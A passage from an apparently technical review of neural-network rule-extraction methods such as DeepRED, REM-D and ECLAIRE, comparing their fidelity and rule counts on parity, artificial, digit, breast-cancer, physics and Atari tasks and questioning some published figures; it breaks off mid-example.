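The higher precision in the replication may partly reflect easier features. These were single digits and groups of digits for MNIST, and single types and pairs of types for lymphoma. Representing these classes directly helps a network tell them apart, while representing a shadow is less useful for following a runway.

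Recall was low because one rule describes only one leaf of the tree. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, joined several leaves with OR. On MNIST, combining the ten best rules for each feature raised average test recall from 59.6 to 85.3 percent and lowered precision by only 0.9 points. But rules that covered at least 95 percent of the training images that have a feature averaged 780 terms, compared with 20 for the best single rule. A short rule about a hidden layer may be short only because it leaves out many cases.

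### The problem of unnamed neurons

Keeping the layers separate gives fewer rules in total, but a single prediction can take longer to follow. With three hidden layers and two terms per rule, explaining one prediction takes 15 rules, one from each tree it depends on. After merging, one rule over the inputs is enough. A doctor might also understand a merged rule about cell size, but would not understand a premise such as h1,2 > 0.746.

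One way to interpret a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it. Mouton and Davel show the average of the training images that reach each branch of their trees. In the tenth layer of one network, neuron 66 was clearly on only for images of 0, so "detects 0" is a reasonable name. Several other neurons responded to a mixture of digits and had no obvious name. The approach also depends on inputs that look meaningful when averaged, which is true of centred digits but not of most photographs.

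Feature-guided analysis instead starts with named features. It requires labelled examples of each one and can find only features that someone thought to label. Trieu and Son raise a similar objection to a 2022 method by João Ferreira and colleagues, which trains additional networks to recognise human-defined concepts in the activations and usually needs experts to label the data.

Human groupings may also be the wrong ones to look for. Formica and colleagues tried all 375 groups of two to four digits on another MNIST network. The best single rule for "0 or 6" covered 98.1 percent of the relevant training images, and the best for "1 or 6" covered 94.3 percent. The rule for "6 or 9", chosen because the digits look alike, covered only 87.9 percent, and the rule for digits with a circle (0, 6, 8 and 9) covered 69.8 percent. They conclude that the network's reasoning does not follow human reasoning.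 The scores may have a weaker explanation, because a group scores high whenever a tree happens to collect most of its images in one leaf, whether or not the network treats those digits as similar.

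## Results on artificial problems with known answers

On real data, nobody knows the correct rules, so it is hard to tell a poor extraction method from a complicated problem. With an artificial dataset, the researcher writes the rule that assigns the classes and can compare the extracted rules with it. Researchers have tested both DeepRED and ECLAIRE this way, and using the hidden layers helped in some tests but not in others.

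### Eight-input parity

In the eight-input XOR problem, also called parity, an example belongs to class 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Of the 256 possible inputs, Zilke used 150 as training examples and kept 106 for testing. Zilke set the network's weights by hand because parity is also hard for a network to learn.

The 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 network consists of seven copies of a small unit that computes the XOR of two values: four for the pairs of inputs, two for the halves and one for the whole. Each unit has two neurons in one layer and a third in the next:

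- "Both 1" has weights 7 and 7 and a bias of −10.
- "Both 0" has weights −7 and −7 and a bias of 3.
- "Exactly one" takes the other two neurons as its inputs, with weights −7 and −7 and a bias of 3.

If we count a neuron as 1 when its weighted sum is positive and as 0 otherwise, the sums for the first pair of inputs are:

| x1 | x2 | Both 1 | Both 0 | Exactly one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
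| 0 | 0 | −10 | 3 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | −4 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −11 | −4 |

This design suits a tree learner well because the network has already split each XOR into three steps that a greedy learner can manage. When C4.5 learns XOR directly, testing either input first gains no information. But "both 1" is true for only one of the four input combinations, so a test on either input gains 0.31 bits. The gain is the same for "both 0", and for "exactly one" when C4.5 predicts it from the other two neurons.

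With all 150 training examples, DeepRED's best rules agreed with the network on every test example. With 75 examples (29 percent of the possible inputs), their fidelity was still over 90 percent, according to slides by Zilke and colleagues. The pedagogical baseline's fidelity never exceeded 50 percent.

The baseline does so badly on parity because changing any one input changes the class, so an unseen input's nearest neighbours all belong to the opposite class. In González's two-input example, a tree that has seen 00, 01 and 10 classifies 11 as odd, whichever input it tests first. With eight inputs, González found that C4.5's accuracy on unseen examples fell as the training data grew. Even when given all 256 inputs, C4.5 returned only a default rule, because no first test has any information gain. This contradicts Zilke and colleagues, who write that the baseline could reproduce parity if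 it had all 256.

DeepRED's perfect rule set has 1,024 terms. This is the minimum, because each of the 128 odd examples needs its own rule that tests all eight inputs.

### How the network's structure saves data

DeepRED can succeed with so few examples because it learns each part of the network separately. For parity with four inputs, Zilke and colleagues point out that four of the 16 possible examples can be enough:

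| Example | x1, x2 | x3, x4 | First pair odd? | Second pair odd? | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0011 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no | 2 |
| 1101 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| 1000 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | yes | no | 1 |
| 0110 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes | 2 |

Each pair of inputs takes all four possible values, so the examples show the full behavior of the first two units. The fourth and fifth columns also contain all four combinations of yes and no, so this is also true of the last unit.

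Four examples can be enough even for eight inputs. The examples 00000000, 11011101, 01110110 and 10101011 contain all four combinations for each of the seven units, although they make up less than 2 percent of the possible input patterns. The number of examples needed to cover every unit therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs, even though each added input doubles the number of possible patterns.

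In practice, DeepRED needs many more examples, because C4.5 also has to learn which inputs matter to each neuron. In the four-input case, the neuron for "x1 and x2 both 1" is on for only one example, 1101. A first test on any of the four inputs gains 0.31 bits, so C4.5 could just as well describe the neuron as x3 = 0 AND x4 = 1. The weights would show that the neuron is not connected to x3 or x4, but DeepRED does not use the weights.

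This probably explains why DeepRED needed more than a small part of the training set. A random sample of 37 examples, about a quarter of the training set, contains all the combinations for all seven units more than 99.9 percent of the time. Yet the smallest share for which Zilke reports sensible rules is one half. The extra examples presumably help by ruling out inputs that match a neuron's activations by chance.

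The bigger reservation is that the knowledge in the network did not come from data. Zilke put the solution into the weights, and DeepRED recovered it. González trained ordinary networks on different shares of the 256 inputs and measured how well they classified the rest:

| Share of inputs used for training | Accuracy on the other inputs |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.3% |
| 25% | 42.6% |
| 50% | 45.9% |
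| 75% | 69.4% |
| 90% | 92.3% |

Zilke's 150 training examples are 59 percent of the inputs. A network trained on these alone would probably have misclassified many of the others, and rules faithful to the network would have reproduced its mistakes.

A network trained in the ordinary way can classify all 256 inputs correctly and still yield inaccurate rules. DeepRED's rules for such networks were never more than 50 percent accurate on unseen inputs, and González and colleagues report that more training data made them worse, as it did for C4.5. When DeepRED had all 256 inputs, its rules for the first hidden layer were 92.8 percent accurate on average, compared with over 98 percent for the later layers. The layers' errors affected different examples, so they added up when DeepRED merged the rules.

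González suggests that C4.5 has the same trouble here as with parity itself, because no single input helps to predict a first-layer neuron. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a neuron's weighted sum either always rises or always falls with a given input. When the data contain all 256 input combinations, any input that affects whether the neuron exceeds a threshold must give some gain. A likelier cause is the size of the rule set needed to describe a neuron. A neuron that is on when at least five of its eight inputs are 1 needs 56 rules with five terms each, while Zilke's "both 1" neuron needs one rule with two terms. This fits González's finding that the first-layer rules became perfectly accurate once pruning had left each neuron with only a few inputs.

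It is also unclear how often the saving in data matters. Someone who has the network can run it on the 106 missing input combinations and record its answers. With 40 on/off inputs, covering every combination would take about a trillion runs, so learning each part separately would be an advantage. But a correct merged rule set for 40-input parity needs about 550 billion rules, so only the unmerged rules would be useful.

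### Two relevant inputs out of ten

The XOR test in the ECLAIRE paper uses a trained network. The dataset has 1,000 examples with ten inputs, of which only the first two affect the class. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons, which was 96.6 percent accurate on test data. The extraction results, averaged over five folds, were:

| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Terms per rule | Time |
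| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECLAIRE | 91.4% ± 2.4 | 87 | 3.0 | 4 s |
| REM-D | 88.2% ± 3.1 | 3,337 | 4.5 | 116 s |
| DeepRED with C5.0 | 88.1% ± 4.0 | 9,150 | 4.8 | 391 s |
| Pedagogical baseline | 53.0% ± 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 s |

The baseline's only rule is a default that gives every example the same class. ECLAIRE's lead in fidelity over REM-D and DeepRED is about as large as the variation between folds, but its rule sets are far smaller.

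ECLAIRE's rules very rarely test any inputs except x1 and x2, while a significant fraction of the rules from REM-D and DeepRED test irrelevant inputs. This may be because REM-D and DeepRED have to describe individual neurons. Training rarely reduces the weights of irrelevant inputs to exactly zero, so an input such as x7 can have some influence on a neuron in the first hidden layer even if it hardly affects the network's answer. ECLAIRE describes groups of examples that the network puts in the same class, and x1 and x2 matter most for these.

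Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues take this as evidence that ECLAIRE better captures how the data were generated. Capturing that process isn't quite the same as describing the network, since a rule that tests x7 could be faithful if the network responds to x7.

Two rules are enough to generate the classes: IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN class 1, and IF x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 THEN class 1, with class 0 as the default. Because the network is 96.6 percent accurate, these two rules would agree with it on 96.6 percent of test examples. All the extraction methods fell at least five percentage points short of this, even though they used dozens or thousands of rules.

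The baseline found nothing partly because greedy learners have a known weakness on XOR. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) proves that, on one kind of XOR data, a tree learner that picks the split with the largest immediate reduction in errors starts with an irrelevant input. A learner that looks two splits ahead finds the two relevant inputs, because splitting on both gives four pure groups.

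*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a more general limit. Let d be the number of inputs, n the number of examples, and δ any number between 0 and 1. If

n ≤ 2^(δ(d−1)/2 − 2)

then the expected squared error of a greedy tree on XOR is at least 1 − δ times the error of always predicting the average. A greedy learner therefore needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even though only two of them matter.

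However, this limit doesn't explain the result for ten inputs, because with δ = 0.5, 800 training examples are too few only if there are at least 48 inputs. With ten, a tree that keeps splitting is likely to test x1 or x2 soon, and the other then becomes informative. C5.0 probably found nothing because of winnowing, the option that discards apparently useless inputs before the tree grows, since x1 and x2 also look useless on XOR data.

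CGXplain's column-generation learner does not need the hidden layers on this task. Hemker and colleagues report that it found almost the exact thresholds used to generate the classes.

### artif-I and the missing rule

Zilke also created two datasets with five inputs each. The input x1 is 0, 0.5 or 1, and x2 is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The other three are random numbers between 0 and 1. In artif-I, an example belongs to class 2 if at least one of these conditions holds, and otherwise to class 1:

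- x1 = x2
- x1 > x2 AND x3 > 0.4
- x3 > x4 AND x4 > x5 AND x2 > 0

The DeepRED paper swaps the two class numbers. Zilke expected the third condition to be hard for the baseline because trees are poor at comparisons such as x3 > x4. The first two are easier, since x1 and x2 have only 15 possible combinations. The trained network was 99.4 percent accurate on test data.

One of DeepRED's rule sets reached a fidelity of about 93 percent with four rules and 12 terms. A comparable rule set from the baseline had about 92 percent fidelity but needed 35 rules and 265 terms. Each of DeepRED's rules predicts class 1 for inputs in these ranges:

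| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | at most 0 | above 0, at most 0.5 | any |
| 2 | at most 0.5 | above 0.5 | any |
| 3 | above 0, at most 0.5 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.38 |
| 4 | above 0.5 | at most 0.75 | at most 0.38 |

(Zilke's thesis prints x1 > 0 in the last rule. That would make the third rule redundant, yet Zilke reports that removing any one of the four costs at least 4 points of fidelity, so x1 > 0.5 is probably what was meant.)

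The first two rules cover exactly the cases where x1 < x2. The other two cover those where x1 > x2 and x3 is low, with a threshold close to the true value of 0.4. No rule corresponds to the third condition, because input pruning had removed x4 and x5.

The missing condition accounts for nearly all of the lost fidelity. It matters mainly when x1 < x2, which is true for 6 of the 15 combinations. Three random numbers are in the order x3 > x4 > x5 one time in six. The rules therefore misclassify about 6/15 · 1/6 = 6.7 percent of examples for this reason alone.

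This result is weak evidence for Zilke and colleagues' suggestion that DeepRED used the network's inner structure to create efficient rules. DeepRED's rules are short because they leave out the difficult part of the problem. The baseline had no input pruning, so it may have used many of its 265 terms to approximate the comparisons between x3, x4 and x5.

A tree over x1, x2 and x3 alone can be just as short. If we write one by hand for the first two conditions, it has four paths to class 1:

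| Path | x1 | x2 | x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | at most 0 | above 0 | any |
| 2 | above 0, at most 0.5 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.4 |
| 3 | above 0, at most 0.5 | above 0.5 | any |
| 4 | above 0.5 | at most 0.75 | at most 0.4 |

These also have 12 terms in total. C4.5 might not find this exact tree, but a fair test would have used the same pruned inputs for the baseline as for DeepRED. It would also have accounted for DeepRED finishing only 11 of its 36 runs on artif-I.

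### artif-II, where the baseline won

The second dataset, artif-II, has the same kinds of inputs as artif-I but replaces the hardest condition. An example belongs to class 1 if it meets either of artif-I's first two conditions or if x5 is above 0.8. The input x4 has no effect. A small tree can represent these classes exactly, with six rules and 21 terms for class 1.

Here the baseline's rules were shorter and much more faithful than DeepRED's. DeepRED's fidelity was about the same as on artif-I. Zilke had expected the baseline to do better on problems that suit decision trees, but explained DeepRED's result only by saying that the inner structure of the network seemed to "confuse" it.

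The form of the network probably explains this. Its neurons compute weighted sums, so it has to build the sharp threshold x5 > 0.8 and the steps in x1 and x2 out of slanted boundaries. DeepRED then makes a chain of approximations, fitting boxes to each slanted boundary and combining the results. The baseline makes only one approximation because it fits boxes directly to classes that are already box-shaped.

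Parity is the reverse case. The class has no short description in terms of the inputs and gives the tree learner no useful first test, but each neuron in Zilke's network has a very short description in terms of the previous layer. Going through the hidden layers helps if the steps inside the network are easier for the tree learner than the whole problem. The failure on trained parity networks shows that a difficult problem is not enough. The network must also have broken the problem into simple parts, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

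### More data did not always help

Zilke expected DeepRED to benefit from more training examples, though less than the baseline would. On artif-II and the letter data, the baseline often improved with more data, but DeepRED often did not improve with more than a quarter of the training set.

One possible reason is that the comparison includes only runs that finished. More examples lead to larger trees, and DeepRED ran out of memory in about a third of its runs on these two datasets. If runs with detailed trees failed more often on the full training set, the remaining runs would have smaller trees or heavier input pruning, and their lower fidelity would reflect these settings instead of the amount of data.

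Overfitting may also contribute. Under Zilke's most permissive setting, C4.5 could keep splitting nodes of any size, so more examples near a neuron's slanted boundary would add more small boxes. A single tree might benefit from the extra detail, but in DeepRED the errors of many such trees could combine during merging. One could separate the two explanations by repeating the runs with enough memory for all of them to finish and comparing only runs with the same tree settings and inputs.

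## Results on medical, physics and character-recognition data

DeepRED clearly beat the pedagogical baseline on two of Zilke's five problems, the artificial problems parity and artif-I. Results were less encouraging on the only real data in those experiments, which were images of handwritten digits and measurements of printed letters. Later studies applied REM-D and ECLAIRE to data on tumours, particle physics and video games.

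### DeepRED on digits and letters

For MNIST, Zilke trained a 784-10-5-2 network to separate handwritten zeros from all other digits. (The DeepRED paper calls this task "1 vs. rest", but a footnote in the thesis explains that class 1 contains the digits that are not zeros.) The network was 98.8 percent accurate on the test images. Two rule sets from each method show the range of results:

| Method | Terms | Fidelity |
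| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepRED | 120,426 | about 94% |
| DeepRED | 1 | 87% |
| Pedagogical baseline | 8 | about 94% |
| Pedagogical baseline | 271 | about 96% |

DeepRED used about 15,000 times as many terms as the baseline to reach the same fidelity. The baseline's rule set had eight terms and came from only a tenth of the training images.

The task suits a decision tree because one pixel separates most of the images. DeepRED's one-term rule agrees with the network on 87 percent of them, while always answering "not zero" would be right for 55 percent. Most zeros are empty in the middle, so the pixel is probably near the centre. Going through the hidden layers makes the task harder because each neuron in the first hidden layer adds up hundreds of pixels, and DeepRED has to describe thresholds on these sums with tests on single pixels. However, only four of the 21 MNIST runs finished, so other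 settings might have given results between the two extremes.

The letter network had 26 outputs, but Zilke extracted rules for only one letter, using 585 examples of that letter and 654 of others. On this task, the rules' fidelity was about 3 points higher than their accuracy, while on the other trained networks the two were almost equal. Zilke takes the gap as a sign that the rules follow the network and not just the data.

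Fidelity can exceed accuracy by at most the network's error rate, and the gap reaches that limit only if the rules repeat all of the network's mistakes. The letter network misclassified 12 of the 438 test examples, or 2.7 percent, so the rules must have repeated nearly all of these mistakes. But 12 examples are not many, and a network and a tree could both misclassify an unusually shaped letter for the same reason. The thesis does not report whether the baseline's rules also repeated these mistakes.

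### REM-D's breast cancer study

Shams and colleagues tested REM-D on METABRIC, a dataset of 1,980 breast cancer patients. They trained networks to predict two properties of a tumour from the activity of about 1,000 genes. The later ECLAIRE paper calls these tasks MB-HIST and MB-ER:

- MB-HIST distinguishes invasive ductal carcinoma (IDC, 1,547 patients) from invasive lobular carcinoma (ILC, 147 patients), the two most common types of breast cancer under the microscope.
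- MB-ER distinguishes tumours with oestrogen receptors (ER+, 1,506 patients) from those without (ER−, 474 patients), which helps doctors decide whether to offer hormone therapy.

Both networks had hidden layers of 128 and 16 neurons. In each of five folds, Shams and colleagues trained a network on four fifths of the patients and tested the rules on the rest:

| Fold | MB-HIST rules | MB-HIST fidelity | MB-ER rules | MB-ER fidelity |
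| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 155 | 90.3% | 178 | 93.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 89.1% | 103 | 95.2% |
| 3 | 137 | 86.1% | 182 | 94.4% |
| 4 | 18 | 92.9% | 14 | 91.9% |
| 5 | 240 | 83.7% | 17 | 88.4% |

Mean fidelity was 88.4 percent for MB-HIST and 92.6 percent for MB-ER. A typical extraction took two or three minutes. Because the number of rules varied so much, Shams and colleagues report medians of 137 and 103 rules. They describe rule sets of this size as easy for clinicians to audit.

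They also suggest that large rule sets contain long, specific rules that generalise poorly. This fits MB-HIST, where the largest rule set had the lowest fidelity and a set of 18 rules had the highest, but not MB-ER, where the two smallest sets had the lowest fidelity.

The MB-HIST figures are hard to interpret because 91.3 percent of the patients have IDC. Always answering "IDC" would be more accurate than the network (88.2 percent) or the rules (88.6 percent). Shams and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight in training and chose the network by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random IDC patient a higher IDC score than a random patient of the other type. The network's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a decision tree, 0.61 for a random forest and 0.5 for guessing.

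In the fifth fold, the rules were 88.8 percent accurate and the network 82.5 percent. The rules can be more accurate than the network only where they disagree with it, so their higher accuracy doesn't make them a better explanation of it. The rules probably classified as "IDC" some patients whom the network wrongly assigned to the rarer class.

### What clinicians could do with the rules

Shams and colleagues wanted clinicians to use the rules in place of the network. For a single patient, the program lists the rules that apply, such as IF CDH1 > 0.4 AND OTUD6B > 0.35 THEN IDC, where CDH1 and OTUD6B are genes. A clinician could also change one of the patient's values and see whether the prediction changes.

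A clinician can check whether a whole rule set makes biological sense by looking at which genes it tests most often. The MB-HIST rules test CDH1 most often. Nearly 80 percent of the ILC rules that test CDH1 require its activity to be low, and all the IDC rules that test it require it to be high. Earlier research had already linked ILC to low CDH1 activity, and CDH1 was among the inputs because Shams and colleagues had added four genes known to differ between the two types. The result is therefore not a discovery, but it is a useful check because CDH1 was only one of 1,004 genes the rules could have tested.

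They then looked for biological processes that involve unusually many of the 50 most frequent genes in the IDC rules. The main ones were the cell cycle and the maintenance of telomeres, the ends of chromosomes. This is weaker evidence, because 1,000 of the 1,004 inputs were already suspected breast cancer genes. Many other selections from the same list might also include unusually many cell-cycle genes.

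Clinicians can also name genes that they consider important, and the program then ranks the rules by this score:

score = (c − w)/(c + w) + c/(w + 4) + c/L + x/(i + 2)

Here c is the number of training patients that the rule classifies correctly, w is the number it misclassifies, and L is the number of terms in the rule. The last part is a bonus for testing a preferred gene, where i is the gene's position in the clinician's list, counting from 0, and x sets the size of the bonus.

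Shams and colleagues used x = 5 and treated all preferred genes as equally important (i = 0), so the bonus was 2.5. This raises the score of a four-term rule that classifies 40 patients correctly and five incorrectly from 15.2 to 17.7. A four-term rule that covers only four patients, all correctly, goes from 3 to 5.5. The bonus therefore mainly promotes rules that cover few patients, which may not be what a clinician wants. For the demonstration, they picked four genes at random, and three of them became more common among the top 70 percent of the rules.

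Finally, clinicians can add rules from other sources. A decision tree fitted to 13 clinical variables, such as age and tumour grade, was 81 percent accurate on MB-ER and gave about 29 rules. Adding these to REM-D's rules raised accuracy from 92.1 to 93.3 percent. Most of the gain came from the two folds where REM-D had found only 14 and 17 rules. The combined set no longer explains the network, because some of the votes come from the tree's rules, which were not extracted from the network.

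### ECLAIRE on five real tasks

The METABRIC study had no pedagogical baseline. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added one when they compared ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED (with C5.0) on the two breast cancer tasks and three others:

- MAGIC has 19,020 simulated telescope recordings, each either a gamma ray or background radiation, with ten inputs.
- MiniBooNE has 130,065 particle events, each either an electron neutrino or background, with 50 inputs.
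- Letters has 20,000 printed capital letters in 26 classes, with 16 inputs that summarise each image.

Each cell gives the mean fidelity and the mean number of rules over five folds:

| Task | Hidden layers | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED with C5.0 | Pedagogical baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MB-ER | 128-16 | 94.7%, 48 rules | 92.3%, 1,573 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 93.0%, 22 rules |
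| MB-HIST | 128-16 | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.4%, 71 rules | 89.3%, 599 rules | 89.3%, 13 rules |
| MAGIC | 64-32-16 | 87.4%, 396 rules | 81.1%, 3,617 rules | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 85.4%, 58 rules |
| MiniBooNE | 128-64-32-16-8 | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 87.3%, 1,183 rules | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.1%, 151 rules |
| Letters | 128-64 | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 4.0%, 13,144 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules |

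ECLAIRE clearly improves on the two older layer-by-layer methods. Its fidelity is at least as high on every task, and it needs fewer rules on every task except MiniBooNE, where the older methods finished in time only with very small trees.

The baseline matched the fidelity of REM-D and DeepRED on MB-HIST and exceeded it on the other four tasks, always with fewer rules. On MB-ER, its 22 rules, learned without the hidden layers, were slightly more faithful to the network than 1,573 rules learned through those layers. Before ECLAIRE, results on these tasks gave no evidence that term-wise substitution through the hidden layers improves fidelity on real data.

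REM-D's rule counts also varied between studies. For MB-ER, it extracted an average of 99 rules in the original study and 1,573 here, although the data and layer sizes were the same and the fidelity was almost the same.

### What ECLAIRE gains over the baseline

The comparison between ECLAIRE and the baseline is much closer. The next table converts the differences in fidelity into test examples and gives ECLAIRE's rule count and running time as multiples of the baseline's:

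| Task | Difference in fidelity | Test examples per fold | Rules | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MB-ER | +1.7 points | 7 of 396 | 2.2 times | 2.9 times |
| MB-HIST | +0.1 points | fewer than 1 of 339 | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| MAGIC | +2.0 points | 76 of 3,804 | 6.9 times | 22 times |
| MiniBooNE | +0.5 points | 130 of 26,013 | 9.9 times | 34 times |
| Letters | −4.6 points | 184 of 4,000 | 2.6 times | 100 times |

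On MB-ER and MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE's lead is larger than either method's standard deviation across folds. On MAGIC, the lead is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 2.5 points, and on MB-HIST, ECLAIRE has almost no lead.

Whether the gains are worth the extra rules depends on the purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that fewer than 50 rules are still easy to inspect, which is reasonable for the two breast cancer tasks. A set of 1,485 rules averaging 5.8 terms each is much harder to defend when 151 rules of about the same length agree with the network almost as often.

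ECLAIRE produces more rules than the baseline, but a larger single C5.0 tree would not have matched its fidelity. On MAGIC and MiniBooNE, the search included minimum split sizes (μ) as low as five examples, which allow larger trees, but the baseline's fidelity was highest at 15.

ECLAIRE's gain over the baseline may not come from the hidden layers, because ECLAIRE also combines many trees by voting, while the baseline uses only one. A fairer baseline would fit several trees to different random samples of the inputs and the network's predictions, then combine their rules by voting. If it matched ECLAIRE with a similar number of rules, the gain would come from the voting. The choice of learner also matters, since CGXplain's pedagogical version later reached 90.4 percent on MAGIC, 3 points more than ECLAIRE.

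On MB-HIST, the nearly equal fidelity figures hide a difference between the methods. Because so many patients have IDC, rules can agree with the network on most patients while missing much of what it says about ILC. The AUC gives equal importance to both types:

| Model | AUC on MB-HIST |
| --- | --- |
| Network | 88.4% |
| ECLAIRE | 77.4% |
| REM-D | 74.5% |
| DeepRED with C5.0 | 73.6% |
| Pedagogical baseline | 72.5% |
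| C5.0 trained on the true classes | 63.5% |

ECLAIRE's 4.9-point lead over the baseline is about as large as the variation between folds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that ECLAIRE's rules are more faithful on unbalanced data. However, they calculated the AUC against the patients' true tumour types, so it measures how well the rules predict tumour type and only indirectly how well they match the network's predictions. A direct test would measure fidelity separately for the patients the network assigns to each type.

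The last row shows that rule extraction can help without using the hidden layers. On MB-HIST, C5.0 reached an AUC of 72.5 percent when it learned from the network's predictions, compared with 63.5 percent when it learned from the true classes. Most of the improvement in the rules on this dataset therefore comes from training a network first. On MAGIC, the same change raised the AUC from 75.6 to 77.8 percent, and ECLAIRE reached 80.2 percent. A network's predictions may be easier to learn from because the network has smoothed out some of the noise in the data.

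### Why ECLAIRE did badly on the letters

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute ECLAIRE's low fidelity on Letters to class imbalance, which makes each premise about a letter true for so few examples that C5.0 may find no rules for it.

The baseline's classes are equally rare, but this probably affects it less because its tree predicts one of 26 letters rather than TRUE or FALSE. If a leaf contains 40 examples of A and 15 each of four other letters, the baseline predicts A, the most common letter. Suppose ECLAIRE's tree for a premise about A has the same leaf, and the premise is true only for the 40 As. The other 60 examples outnumber them, so the leaf predicts FALSE and ECLAIRE gets no rule from it.

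This might also explain why ECLAIRE caught up with the baseline when CART replaced C5.0. CART did best with practically no minimum split size, so it could keep splitting until most leaves contained only TRUE or only FALSE examples. In such leaves, requiring a majority gives the same prediction as requiring only the most votes.

Losing rules also reduces accuracy more with 26 classes. When no rule applies, ECLAIRE predicts a default class, and a fixed letter is right only about one time in 25, whereas a default of "IDC" on MB-HIST would be right for nine patients out of ten.

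ECLAIRE*, which also learns rules directly from the inputs, did better than the baseline but still disagreed with the network on more than a third of the letters. The network was 95 percent accurate, so none of the C5.0 rule sets is a usable explanation of it.

DeepRED's failure here is consistent with its success on Zilke's letter task. Zilke extracted rules for a single letter that made up nearly half the examples. In the later experiment, DeepRED had to identify every letter, each of which was rare in the data, and its trees could split only nodes with at least 4,800 examples.

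### Problems with the reported figures

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used the test data to choose μ. They also used it to choose the network for each task except METABRIC, where they reused the earlier design. Choosing μ this way could easily matter for differences of one or two points, though it helps the baseline as well as ECLAIRE.

REM-D and DeepRED had low fidelity on the larger tasks, but they were limited to six hours on a laptop and might do better with more time. ECLAIRE might also do better on MAGIC with a lower μ, since its best result there came at μ = 50, the lowest value tried.

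The paper gives the network's accuracy as 97.9 ± 0.3 percent for both MB-ER and MiniBooNE, but the MiniBooNE figure conflicts with the paper's other results. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE's rules disagree with the network on 5.4 percent of the test examples. If the network were right on 97.9 percent, the rules would have to be right on at least 92.5 percent, but the paper reports 91.4. The baseline's figures lead to a similar contradiction. If the figures for the rules are correct, the network's accuracy on MiniBooNE is at most 96.8 percent. The 97.9 is probably a copying error from MB-ER. It does not affect the fidelity results, because fidelity measures only how often the rules agree with the network.

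The ECLAIRE paper states that it used exactly the same training process on METABRIC as Shams and colleagues, but it trained its networks for 150 passes through the data instead of 50. This may be why the MB-ER network was 97.9 percent accurate in the ECLAIRE paper and 95.7 percent in the earlier study.

### Later uses and comparisons

Grandien and colleagues provide the main test of ECLAIRE by a separate group. In their Atari experiments, the rules often played nearly as well as the network when the program knew the exact position of every object. They then replaced the exact positions with those from an object detector that had learned from unlabelled images:

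| Game | Inputs | Hidden layers | Network | ECLAIRE's rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | full set | 2 | 16.8 | −7.6 |
| Pong | reduced set | 2 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| Boxing | full set | 2 | 65.0 | 51.8 |
| Boxing | full set | 1 | 56.8 | 9.2 |

The two Pong networks earned the same average reward, but one set of extracted rules won comfortably and the other lost. For comparison, random play scores −20.7 in Pong and a human player scores 9.3.

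Reward is a harsher test than fidelity because a mistake in a game, unlike one in a classification task, affects what happens next. A wrong move can lead to positions unlike those from which ECLAIRE learned its rules. Rules that agree with the network on most moves can therefore still lose if they fail when the ball arrives.

Grandien and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the rules as explanations because there were too many, with long premises. Often several rules recommending different moves applied at once, so a reader has to count votes to find out what the program will do. They suggest tuning ECLAIRE for simpler rules or trying other methods. They did not also learn rules directly from the network's moves, so their experiments do not show whether using the hidden layers helped.

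*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) reports running the original programs on MB-ER, MB-HIST and MAGIC, but its accuracy and fidelity figures for ECLAIRE match the 2021 results to the decimal, including the standard deviations. Only the running times clearly differ, such as 240 seconds instead of 58 on MAGIC. The comparison therefore adds little independent confirmation of ECLAIRE's results.

*NEUROLOGIC* also seems to understate the baseline's fidelity on MB-ER. It gives 89.3 percent, which is the 2021 figure for MB-HIST. The 2021 figure for MB-ER was 93.0 percent, slightly higher than the 92.7 percent *NEUROLOGIC* reports for its own method. On MAGIC, however, its method has a clear advantage, with 90.8 percent compared with 85.4 percent for the baseline.

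The 2026 work adds little evidence about ECLAIRE on real data. *xDNN(ASP)* compares the methods only on artificial problems. *Bern2Edge* (2026) aims to produce compact rules for small devices. It uses networks whose activation functions are polynomials learned during training, and derives candidate rules from the shapes of these functions rather than by fitting trees to activations.

### The size of the networks

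The MiniBooNE network is the deepest trained network in the ECLAIRE experiments, with five hidden layers, 248 hidden neurons and about 17,000 weights. Zilke's hand-built parity network also has five hidden layers, but only 20 hidden neurons. The METABRIC networks have only two hidden layers but the most weights, about 130,000, because each of the 128 neurons in the first hidden layer connects to every gene.

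*NEUROLOGIC* extracts rules from DistilBERT, a language model with six transformer layers, to explain how the model labels emotions in Twitter posts. Because the method needs only one layer, it can connect that layer's activations directly to keywords in the text.

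## Checking extracted rules against the network

Researchers measure fidelity on test examples, but a rule covers a whole region of inputs, and the test examples include only a few points in that region. A high score therefore does not show that the rule holds for every input it covers.

### Agreement on a sample

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 that predicts class 1 if x1 + x2 > 1 and class 2 otherwise. Suppose an extraction method produces this rule:

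- IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 > 0.4 THEN class 1

Five test examples satisfy the premise:

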